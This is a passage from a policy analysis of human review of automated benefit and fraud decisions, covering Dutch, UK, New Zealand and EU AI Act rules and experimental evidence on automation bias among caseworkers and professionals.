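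The same reasoning can apply inside a benefits agency where a model flags claims and a caseworker stops the payments. If the caseworker stops nearly every flagged payment, the flag is in effect the decision, and the agency needs a law that allows it. The careless reviewer in the worked example would presumably fail this test. But a perfect reviewer with near-perfect software would uphold just as many flags, so a court would have to find out what officials did before they agreed with the score.

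Credit scoring is also simpler than benefit checks in that a bad score leads more or less directly to a refusal. A flag on a benefit claim usually leads to questions first, and the claimant may never lose any money.

### When a flag counts as a decision

In April 2024 the Dutch government asked the national data protection authority whether software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checking required new legislation. The authority's reply, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), interprets "decision" very broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. Flagging a claim is therefore a decision, and whether the Article 22 ban applies depends on how serious the consequences are.

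Routine checks normally fall below the threshold. In the authority's view, people are not significantly affected if they have to send in more information, wait longer for an answer, or are more likely to have real mistakes discovered. An unannounced home visit prompted by software alone does meet the threshold, as does passing a list of supposed risks to other public bodies, or flagging a person every year because the software flagged her once. The authority drew partly on rulings by the Amsterdam appeal court about the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber, where automated profiles could reduce drivers' income or put their taxi licences at risk. The test is whether that kind of decision can seriously affect people, even if it did not do so in the case at hand.

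DWP's practice of suspending benefits when claimants don't send in their bank statements shows how hard it can be to tell a routine check from one that significantly affects people. If a Dutch agency worked this way, the request on its own would probably count as routine. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that a greater chance of serious consequences can be a significant effect in itself. A flag that regularly leads to suspended payments for people who were ill or could not manage the upload might well have such an effect, even though an official signs each suspension. The official would then have to consider whether the case called for suspending the payment, as well as correctly applying the rule about missing replies.

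The advice treats fixed rules more leniently than profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The same threshold can be either, depending on why the agency uses it. An agency that selects everyone above a certain amount because the law sets a different rate there is applying the law. If it selects them because people above that amount tend to make mistakes, it is profiling them. It is also profiling everyone below the amount, since it has sorted them into a low-risk group.

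Dutch law lets public bodies fully automate decisions that do not rely on profiling. The rationale is that a person adds nothing when the rules alone determine the outcome, as in an award of child benefit. The authority found the law defective because it leaves each agency to devise its own safeguards, when under the GDPR the law itself should bind agencies to them. General administrative law therefore has to supply the safeguards.

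One of the authority's rules bears directly on wrongful stops. An agency may make a purely financial decision without first hearing from the person affected only if a later objection can fully undo the harm. The authority concludes that the software has to recognise cases where an objection can't do this, such as a large and unexpected demand for money from someone with a low income, and pass them to a human reviewer. This is a sensible way to decide which cases a person reviews, because it is based on the harm to the claimant if the decision is wrong, while most rules on review concern how the software reached its decision.

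For risk selection based on profiling, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets five conditions under which an agency can do without a special law:

- It has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it in advance.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- The flag has consequences for the claimant only after meaningful human involvement.
- The flag does not automatically have other significant effects, for example because the agency stores it and uses it elsewhere.
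- The claimant can find out about the selection, at the latest when she receives the decision.

An agency may give less detail if openness would seriously undermine its checks. But it may not use selection criteria that nobody can examine, such as the weights in a neural network, if that would prevent the claimant from showing in court that the selection was discriminatory. This strict position could rule out many machine-learning models that find fraud quite well.

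The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt argued that the advice's five conditions are hard to derive from Article 22, and that the authority overlooked the right to private life, on which a Dutch court had relied when it struck down SyRI. Ministers responded in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025). They conceded that the conditions do not fully match Article 22, because they are meant for risk selection that falls outside the ban. They agreed that any intrusion on privacy needs a basis in law and must be necessary and proportionate. They added that this basis can be the law that gives the agency its task. This leaves claimants with little protection if the task is broadly worded.

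The ministers saw no conflict with SCHUFA either, because an official reviews a flagged case before any consequences follow. This defence is sound only if the review is meaningful, and the ministers acknowledged that nobody had definitively settled what makes a review meaningful. They still told parliament that, as far as they knew, agencies used risk selection only to decide whether to look into a case, and that consequences followed only after meaningful review.

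### What a Dutch official has to know

The 2024 advice is more specific than the European guidelines about what a reviewer must do. The reviewer has to know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision, and has to check whether the assumption behind the flag is true of the person flagged. The authority's example is a rule that flags first-time home owners because they often make mistakes in their tax returns. The official has to find out whether the flagged home owner made one. If the official does not know how the rule works, the review does not count as meaningful, and the agency has made an automated decision without a legal basis.

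Checking the assumption partly answers Huq's objection to blaming people on the basis of statistics about others. But it is hard to reconcile with DWP's practice of hiding one model's risk scores from caseworkers. Reviewers who don't know why a claim was flagged can't test the reason for flagging it. They may have to check everything instead, including parts of the claimant's life unrelated to the flag. An agency could perhaps address this by showing reviewers the reason after they have assessed the claim, though by then they may already have read more than they needed.

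The authority published fuller guidance on 23 July 2025, which Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority asks organisations to let the reviewer weigh relevant factors that the algorithm did not use and to provide a clear interface that counters automation bias. The authority also considers timing and management important.

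Two weeks later the authority applied these ideas to the Dutch tax administration. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) explains that a review may not be meaningful if the official cannot take individual circumstances into account, including information that only the person concerned can supply. Under this standard, our reviewer would need to hear from the cleaner. He must also be able and willing to go against the algorithm. If time pressure or a confusing system hampers him, the law may treat the decision as fully automated even though he took part.

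In 2024 the authority wanted officials to know the "precise" working of the selection rule, but it now requires them to understand it at least in general terms. The new requirement is more realistic, since few officials could explain exactly how a learned model weighs its inputs. It is also harder to enforce, because almost anyone can describe a fraud model in general terms after an hour's training.

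The tax administration had reported more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest from about 1994. They select tax returns rather than benefit claims, but the same legal test applies to both. Its answers gave the authority a rare overview of how a large agency runs such tools:

| Question | Answer, as a share of the tools |
|---|---|
| Does a person intervene? | Yes for over 75%, no for nearly 15%, otherwise unknown |
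| How did staff arrive at the selection criteria? | General experience for 40%, statistical analysis for under 10%, no record for nearly 15% |
| Do the criteria include protected traits, such as age, sex or nationality? | Yes for over 20% |
| Had anyone assessed the data protection risks? | Yes for under 10% |

The tools without human involvement are not necessarily unlawful, since some may have no significant effects. But the figures are hard to reconcile with what ministers had told parliament a month earlier. In the first row, the tax administration counted tools where a person was involved, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told it to find out whether that involvement was meaningful. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie* (2025), a note to the responsible minister, reports the authority's conclusion that the available information was not enough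 to establish whether the tax administration complied with Article 22.

In its covering letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens demanded a plan by 1 December for testing every tool. It also expects evidence about results, at least for the software. The tax administration has to show that its selection helps to find more breaches than random sampling alone would. DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, which seem to have done no better than random selection, might not meet that requirement. The authority also recommends drawing a random sample alongside the algorithm's selection, to check whether the algorithm selects some group too often.

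In *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that the tax administration's plan arrived on time and is a solid basis, but that success will depend on how the administration carries it out. The administration means to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and to repair them after that. If it falls behind, the authority may use heavier enforcement.

The Dutch rules go furthest on the reviewer's powers and knowledge. To check results, an agency has to compare the software's selections with random selection, but nobody has asked it to measure how many wrong flags its officials clear.

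### The UK's move to a right of challenge

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one from a prohibition "to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

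Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts such decisions where they use sensitive data, such as health records. An agency could still automate a decision on a disability benefit, but it would normally need a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the automation. Other solely automated decisions need only the safeguards in Article 22C, which require the agency to tell the claimant about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she wants it. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

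An agency can now choose between involving a person before a decision is made and providing one afterwards on request. The second option is cheaper and may be adequate where errors are rare and easy to spot. But like an appeal, it depends on claimants to find the errors, and those who are ill, busy or afraid of the agency may never ask for a person.

If the agency takes the first course and meaningfully involves a person, the decision is not solely automated, so the Article 22C safeguards no longer apply, though ordinary appeal rights remain. This gives the agency a reason to describe its review as meaningful, as Wagner feared.

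Much therefore depends on how strictly the regulator defines the term. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published on 31 March, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
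- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case. An agency that checked a random tenth of the 6,500 flags in the worked example could learn a lot about its error rate, but it would still have made 5,850 decisions without meaningful involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement either, because designers do their work long before anyone applies. This seems to be the right reading of the statute, though it means agencies get no credit here for the work of designers, who could prevent the most errors.

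The ICO also wants a record of how the reviewer was involved in the decision. If agencies keep that record when reviewers confirm a flag as well as when they override one, it could ease the pressure on reviewers that Sterz and colleagues described.

The draft is weakest on new facts. Its example of meaningful involvement is a personnel manager who reviews the clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness, but nobody asks the employee why she was late or whether the clock was right. A benefits officer who did the same with the cleaner's payroll record could meet all five criteria and still stop her benefits over a wage she never received. The Dutch authority's reference to information from the person concerned would make that decision harder to defend.

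The draft is also unclear about how it applies to fixed rules. ICO treats a benefit award as solely automated if a system evaluates entitlement "based on profiling". But it does not count software as making a decision when the software only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Benefit rules are far more complicated, and refusing someone a benefit clearly has legal effects. Still, an agency could argue that software which cuts an award after a payroll report is only applying Parliament's rules. If it succeeded, the safeguards would not cover a system much like robodebt. Dutch officials could not easily make this argument, because their authority treats a fully automated tax assessment as a decision even when the software only applies fixed rules.

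British claimants cannot count on SCHUFA to protect them either. The Court decided it after Britain had left the EU, so UK courts may consider it but do not have to follow it. The new law does take a somewhat similar approach, requiring an agency to consider how far a decision relies on profiling.

The guidance was still forthcoming in mid-November 2026, according to ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November. The consultation had closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the regulator's work programme, ICO's *Technology*, scheduled the final version for "Winter 2026". The older guidance remains available in the meantime, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), but it describes a law that Parliament has replaced. A code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, and courts will have to take it into account. The code is not expected to take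 effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

Agencies could use clear guidance, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. British rules now require a human to be involved either before the decision or afterwards on request, and the draft adds provisions on reviewers' powers and training. The draft does not require an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors.

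### New Zealand's wider permission

New Zealand has gone further towards letting software decide, with a 2026 law that allows the government to automate more kinds of benefit decisions. The country's Privacy Act has no counterpart to Article 22, so claimants have no general right to have a person involved before the decision. They can ask for a review afterwards and then appeal.

There is a respectable case for automating decisions when the facts are undisputed and the rule leaves no discretion. A clerk who retypes the answer only delays the payment, and Huq would add that he may introduce mistakes. The case is stronger for approving claims than for stopping payments. Automatic approval gets money to someone quickly, and the agency can usually correct an overpayment later, whereas an automatic stop puts the burden of correcting a mistake on the claimant just as she loses her income. Somebody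 could have prevented the wrongful suspensions over unprocessed reconfirmation forms by looking at the forms before the payments stopped, without making any complicated judgement about the claimants.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It lists AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A supplier can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that a system does only a narrow or preparatory task, but systems that profile people do not qualify for this exception. A model that scores claimants to help decide whose benefit to cut is therefore very unlikely to qualify. The classification of a model that only chooses which claims to check is more debatable, because its supplier might argue that it does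 not evaluate eligibility at all.

The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would probably exclude Catalonia's energy-poverty system, which is a set of coded eligibility rules, and robodebt's arithmetic. Such systems can still make the same mistake in thousands of cases, but because the Act doesn't cover them, claimants have to rely on the GDPR and administrative law.

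Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Before first using such a system, public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight arrangements.

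These duties divide the work more sensibly than Article 22 does, because they assign each problem to whoever can solve it. A reviewer can't make up for an interface that hides how uncertain a score is, nor can a designer give the reviewer authority to restart a payment. The Act does less for the individual claimant at the point of review, because overseeing a system doesn't necessarily require anyone to examine each case. An official might watch a dashboard of error rates and intervene when they rise. This could satisfy Article 14 without helping the cleaner, although Article 22 would still apply to the decision about her.

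The start date for these requirements has been uncertain. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems of this kind, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original text also gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance, unless their design changes significantly before then. A fraud model that an agency installed in 2024 and left unchanged could therefore run for years before Article 14 applied to it.

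Article 14 also names automation bias, which few laws do. The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system makes recommendations for a person to act on. A warning on the screen or a training session might satisfy this duty, but a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still give in to it. The requirement that oversight be effective could in principle demand evidence about results. But the article sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that an overseer must catch, and does not tell agencies to test overseers by planting known errors among the flags.

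## Controlled experiments on people who receive a machine's advice

An agency would struggle to use its own files to measure what share of a machine's wrong outputs its officials catch, because it would have to reinvestigate closed cases. In an experiment, researchers choose the cases and usually know the right answers, so they can count the mistakes people catch.

Researchers also decide at random who gets the advice. If caseworkers chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, those who used it might give better answers only because better caseworkers are more likely to try new tools. Random assignment spreads good and bad caseworkers roughly evenly between the groups, so any large difference in their answers is probably due to the advice.

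The tasks in these experiments are usually artificial. Participants see a few facts on a screen, and their mistakes have no real consequences. People who don't care about the answer may follow a machine to finish sooner, which would exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this suspicion. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias, and five of those used online workers with no stake in the task. The four studies that found none all gave specialists a task that fitted their own work.

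An experiment can also understate the problem, because participants know they are being studied and don't have hundreds of other cases waiting. Participants in these experiments couldn't phone the claimant, so the results show only how well people judge advice using what they already know or can see.

### Food-benefit questions and a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday benefits work. It tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes, but government staff decide the claims. Bad advice from a caseworker can still do harm, for example by discouraging an eligible person from applying.

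The researchers based their questions on official records of common SNAP errors, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions. They drafted the questions with a language model, and two specialists in SNAP quality control confirmed each answer. One question asks whether a person can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. A pensioner can, but a younger adult without a legal disability can't.

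Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers prepared these suggestions in advance. They collected real answers from language models, picked the most helpful correct answer and the most plausible wrong one, and fixed how many wrong ones each caseworker would see. The chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. The models are now old, but this matters little because the researchers set the accuracy themselves.

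| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| Low (53–73%) | 26 | 57% |
| Medium (80–93%) | 17 | 73% |
| High (96–100%) | 51 | 76% |

An accuracy of 49% is well above the 20–25% that guessing would have scored, and the questions were deliberately hard. The researchers had also asked participants not to look anything up. At work they could have opened the policy manual, so a chatbot would probably help them less there than it did in the experiment.

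The advice made caseworkers more accurate but no faster. They took a median of about 37 seconds per question with it and 38 without. Their accuracy also did not change significantly when the researchers switched the hypothetical person's age or gender in questions where neither affected the correct answer.

Gosciak and colleagues had wrong chatbot suggestions for 35 questions. Unaided caseworkers got 38% of these questions right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. The harm was greatest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. On these, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction is worrying. Most of these caseworkers presumably knew the right answer, or would have worked it out, and gave it up when the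 chatbot suggested a wrong one. Wagner and the British regulator both ask that reviewers know the rules, but knowing them was not enough to protect these caseworkers from wrong suggestions.

Correct suggestions helped most on hard questions, where they raised accuracy from 22% to 68%. But caseworkers still rejected many correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, and then began to lag behind. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It is clearest with the chatbot that was always right. Departing from its advice always meant a wrong answer, yet caseworkers who had it scored 65% on hard questions.

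The plateau matters to an agency deciding how to spend its money. Moving from a medium-quality to a high-quality chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by only three percentage points, and with groups this small, that gain could be due to chance. The chatbot that inspired the experiment, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so it was already near the point where further improvements to the software did little to help caseworkers. It answered 76% correctly on a sample of the same questions in open-ended form.

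Caseworkers also have to choose to use the chatbot. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot in which about 65% of those with access used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time.

### Too much trust and too little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Anyone who can't tell good advice from bad will make both errors, so the two don't necessarily come from different kinds of people.

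This seems to be what happened to the SNAP caseworkers. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and this share did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Suppose a caseworker gets 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right, and follows 70 of them without being able to tell which are right. On average, she will accept 14 wrong suggestions and reject 24 right ones. Telling her to trust the chatbot more would lead her to reject fewer right suggestions but accept more wrong ones.

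In the worked example, a benefits reviewer who upheld 70% of flags in this way would leave 3,430 wrongful stops in place and clear 480 ineligible claims. The careful reviewer leaves 490 wrongful stops and clears 160 ineligible claims. He does better because he has some way of finding out which flags are wrong, not because he is more trusting or sceptical by temperament.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. This supports Huq's claim that a human check can add mistakes, at least where the person has no information that the software lacks.

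### Whether professionals correct a biased tool

People may accept a machine's mistakes more readily about some groups than others, and an average can hide this difference. Green, the critic of oversight policies, and Yiling Chen looked for it in experiments published in 2019. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) summarise the results in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Members of the public read details of arrests and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend, with or without a risk score. They relied on the score more when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. The tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief is called selective adherence.

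The participants were not judges, however, and professionals might be more careful. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The team first recruited 528 "applicants" from the general public. To simulate work, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To simulate borrowing, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to give back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The generic model used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The fair model left both traits out.

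Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicants performed well. One group decided alone, another saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's grades. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of model they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. Professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, and rated the two models as about equally fair. But they didn't follow either very often. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

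The results for gender and nationality differ:

- Gender: professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model. The generic model pushed choices towards men.
- Nationality: professionals who decided alone favoured Germans overall, though the Italian professionals did not. The generic model led people to choose fewer Italians. The fair model did not remove the German professionals' preference for Germans.

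The team's two accounts of how the generic model affected gender discrimination differ slightly. The conference paper describes a switch to discrimination against women. The results chapter of the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), describes less discrimination against men, with a reversal among male professionals. In both accounts, the model offset one bias with another, which does not amount to oversight.

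For nationality, the generic model most affected Italian professionals, who had not disadvantaged Italians when they decided alone. They were reluctant to follow the model's overall advice, but this didn't protect Italian applicants from its bias.

The fair model failed with nationality because the professionals could still see that trait on the screen, even though the software ignored it. A benefits agency could hide nationality from reviewers when it isn't legally relevant to the claim, which would also serve data minimisation. The agency might still need the data elsewhere to check whether its decisions discriminate.

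Leaving out gender and nationality lowered the models' measured accuracy by about seven percentage points, but professionals got little use from the extra accuracy. In the lending task, following the generic model would have earned them about 120 points per loan, and following the fair one about 115. They actually earned 110 and 107, about the same as the 109 earned by those with no model.

The task was unrealistic, since few recruiters hire people to add up numbers. The incentives were more realistic, because participants were paid for good predictions and not penalised for discrimination, much as an official with a savings target might be rewarded for stopping payments. In 13 follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They lacked fitting intentions as well as knowledge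 by the standard of Sterz and colleagues.

### Three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer to a machine more than to a human expert. In their experiments, participants imagined sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers randomly told participants that the score came from either an algorithm or human consultants, and in both cases said it was 95% accurate.

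The written evaluations contradicted the scores, so participants had to decide which to believe. The teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed evaluation, and a colleague with a better score had the worst one. In the second and third experiments, some participants saw a typical Dutch surname for the teacher with the lowest score, and others saw a common Moroccan-Dutch one.

The table shows the share of participants who followed the score and dismissed that teacher. The comparison of surnames includes only participants of Dutch descent.

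| Participants | Algorithm's score | Human experts' score | Dutch surname | Moroccan-Dutch surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the three experiments found automation bias. The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the human experts.

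The results on selective adherence conflict. Citizens were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch surname, but the evidence is thin. It passes the usual statistical threshold only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the other direction. The bias was no stronger when the score came from an algorithm. The gap between surnames was larger with human experts, although that difference may also be due to chance. Replacing an expert with software would therefore not have removed the bias, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would have made the bias worse.

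Civil servants did the reverse and were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan-Dutch name. They took part weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them wary. In support, participants who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the experts. But civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they should, especially since the survey panel was linked to the government. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show how long any wariness would last.

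About nine in ten Dutch participants overrode a score that they believed to be 95% accurate, while many SNAP caseworkers dropped a right answer because a chatbot disagreed. One likely reason for the difference is that the Dutch participants had the contrary evidence on the screen, in plain words, next to the score, while the caseworkers had only their own memory of the rules. If so, a reviewer might readily override a flag with the cleaner's payslip in front of him, but uphold the same flag if he only felt that the wage looked odd.

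The task in the Dutch experiments also had no right answer, because the teachers were imaginary and nobody could say which would have done worst. The experiments measure participants' independence from the machine, which is useful only when the machine is wrong. If the score really were 95% accurate, going against it would usually be a mistake.

### Explaining the advice

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main approaches that designers have taken to over-reliance. One is to push people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other is to help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Explanations are the most popular form of the second approach, and their results have been disappointing.

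Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and they accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% for the rest. They caught 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Their decisions were more accurate overall, but only because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right.

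The experiment also tested a more detailed display, which showed some participants the AI's separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications alongside its overall verdict. The added detail made them accept more correct advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but catch fewer errors (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The drop in caught errors came from cases where the two assessments agreed. In those cases, participants who saw the assessments caught 25% of the errors, while those who did not caught 37.5%. Participants treated agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was no more accurate when its assessments agreed.

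Reviewers can make the same mistake with benefits records. If the cleaner's employer reports a false wage to the tax authority and the benefits agency copies it from there, a reviewer will find the same figure in two databases and may take the match as confirmation, even though both figures come from one error.

An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept advice is useful only if the advice is mostly right. In the worked example, three-quarters of the flags are wrong. If benefits reviewers reacted to a more detailed display as the car buyers did, they would let through about 300 more wrongful stops and catch only about 80 more ineligible claims. An agency could test the display with accurate software, find that decisions improve, and then make its own decisions worse by using the display with a poor fraud model.

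In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a language model as a second adviser. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from a simple model. GPT-4 then explained how each fact about the person might support the recommendation. These explanations did not significantly improve decisions, whether participants saw them all at once or one at a time. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had asked GPT-4 to justify the recommendation even when it was wrong.

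In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which pieces of the analysis to show, based on how earlier participants had reacted to them. People then saw fewer pieces, made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice. This is one of the few clear successes, but a benefits agency would find it awkward to copy. The agency would need many past cases in which it knew both the correct answer and how reviewers had responded. Reviewers would also depend on a second piece of software to judge when to doubt the first, which makes it harder to call the judgement their own.

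According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations prevent people from blindly accepting bad advice only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A list of the factors behind a risk score doesn't do this, because a reviewer can't check a pattern in thousands of other people's files. A flag is easier to check if it names the employer, amount and date of the disputed wage, because the cleaner can confirm or deny each of them. Gosciak and colleagues similarly suggest that chatbots could quote the policy manual word for word, and are studying whether this makes caseworkers more accurate.

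### Delay, effort and training

The other approach, which researchers call cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept advice. A reviewer might have to record a judgement before seeing the advice, or wait for it to appear. Mishra and colleagues note that these techniques reduce over-reliance but demand more effort, which is a serious drawback for someone with five minutes to review each flag. DWP goes further by hiding one model's risk scores from caseworkers.

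*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. It therefore seems sensible and cheap to make clearing a flag as easy as confirming one, though this wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't know that the flag is wrong.

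Laws and regulators rely heavily on training, but these experiments offer little evidence to support that. Among the SNAP caseworkers, years of experience were only weakly associated with accuracy. In the chatbot pilot, Chen and colleagues found the heaviest users at sites that took an active part in training. That is evidence that training gets people to use a tool, but it doesn't show whether training helps them notice when the tool is wrong.

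People learn little from practice if they never find out how their decisions turned out, and the recruiters and bankers in the European study complained that they had not found out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, although the study did not test this. Feedback about the software alone may not be enough, and a benefits reviewer would also need to know which of his own decisions were wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe an earlier experiment on predicting reoffending in which members of the public did not significantly change their decisions in response to an algorithm, even after learning that it was highly accurate.

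## Trials and natural experiments in working agencies

Outside the laboratory, officials can look up a file, ask a colleague or stop opening the tool. Researchers can still assign the tool's advice at random, and they can also follow what happens to the people affected. Such trials are rare, and the most informative one concerns child protection rather than benefits.

### A risk score for child protection teams

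American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, and they cannot visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025, revised February 2026) studies how social workers in a large Colorado county choose which reports to investigate. Each weekday morning, teams of about five go through the new reports. For each one, they read out the allegation, look up the family's history and must all agree on a response. They investigate about 30% of reports, and many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

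The county gave the teams a score from 1 to 20 for each child, estimating how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. The chance is 48% at a score of 20 and less than 0.5% at a score of 1. The model uses several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with the agency, but leaves out race, ethnicity, disability and the new allegation. Managers encouraged the teams to check the score but left the decision to them, and trained them on cases where the score alone would mislead. For example, a child with no history may get a low score even when the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

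For 17 months from November 2020, the software showed the scores for randomly chosen households and withheld them for the rest. The study covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills tested whether decisions improved by linking the children to statewide hospital records. Starting 30 days after each report, they counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and emergencies that better care might have prevented. Admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. An index combining all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. The teams investigated the same share of reports with the score as without it.

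These results are encouraging but tentative. If the score had no effect, chance would still produce a difference in injuries this large about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The figure for the combined index is 4.6%, below the threshold, but the researchers had not decided in advance how to combine the six outcomes, and other reasonable methods give figures of up to 10%.

Coding errors also disrupted the random assignment. Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children whose original group they could not establish, and adjusted for a later fault that put too many large sets of siblings in the group with scores. Another 80 children moved into that group partway through. On the most pessimistic assumption about those 80, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.041 and is no longer significant. Reassuringly, when a technical problem hid a score that teams tried to look up, the children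 did no better than those in the control group.

### How the score helped

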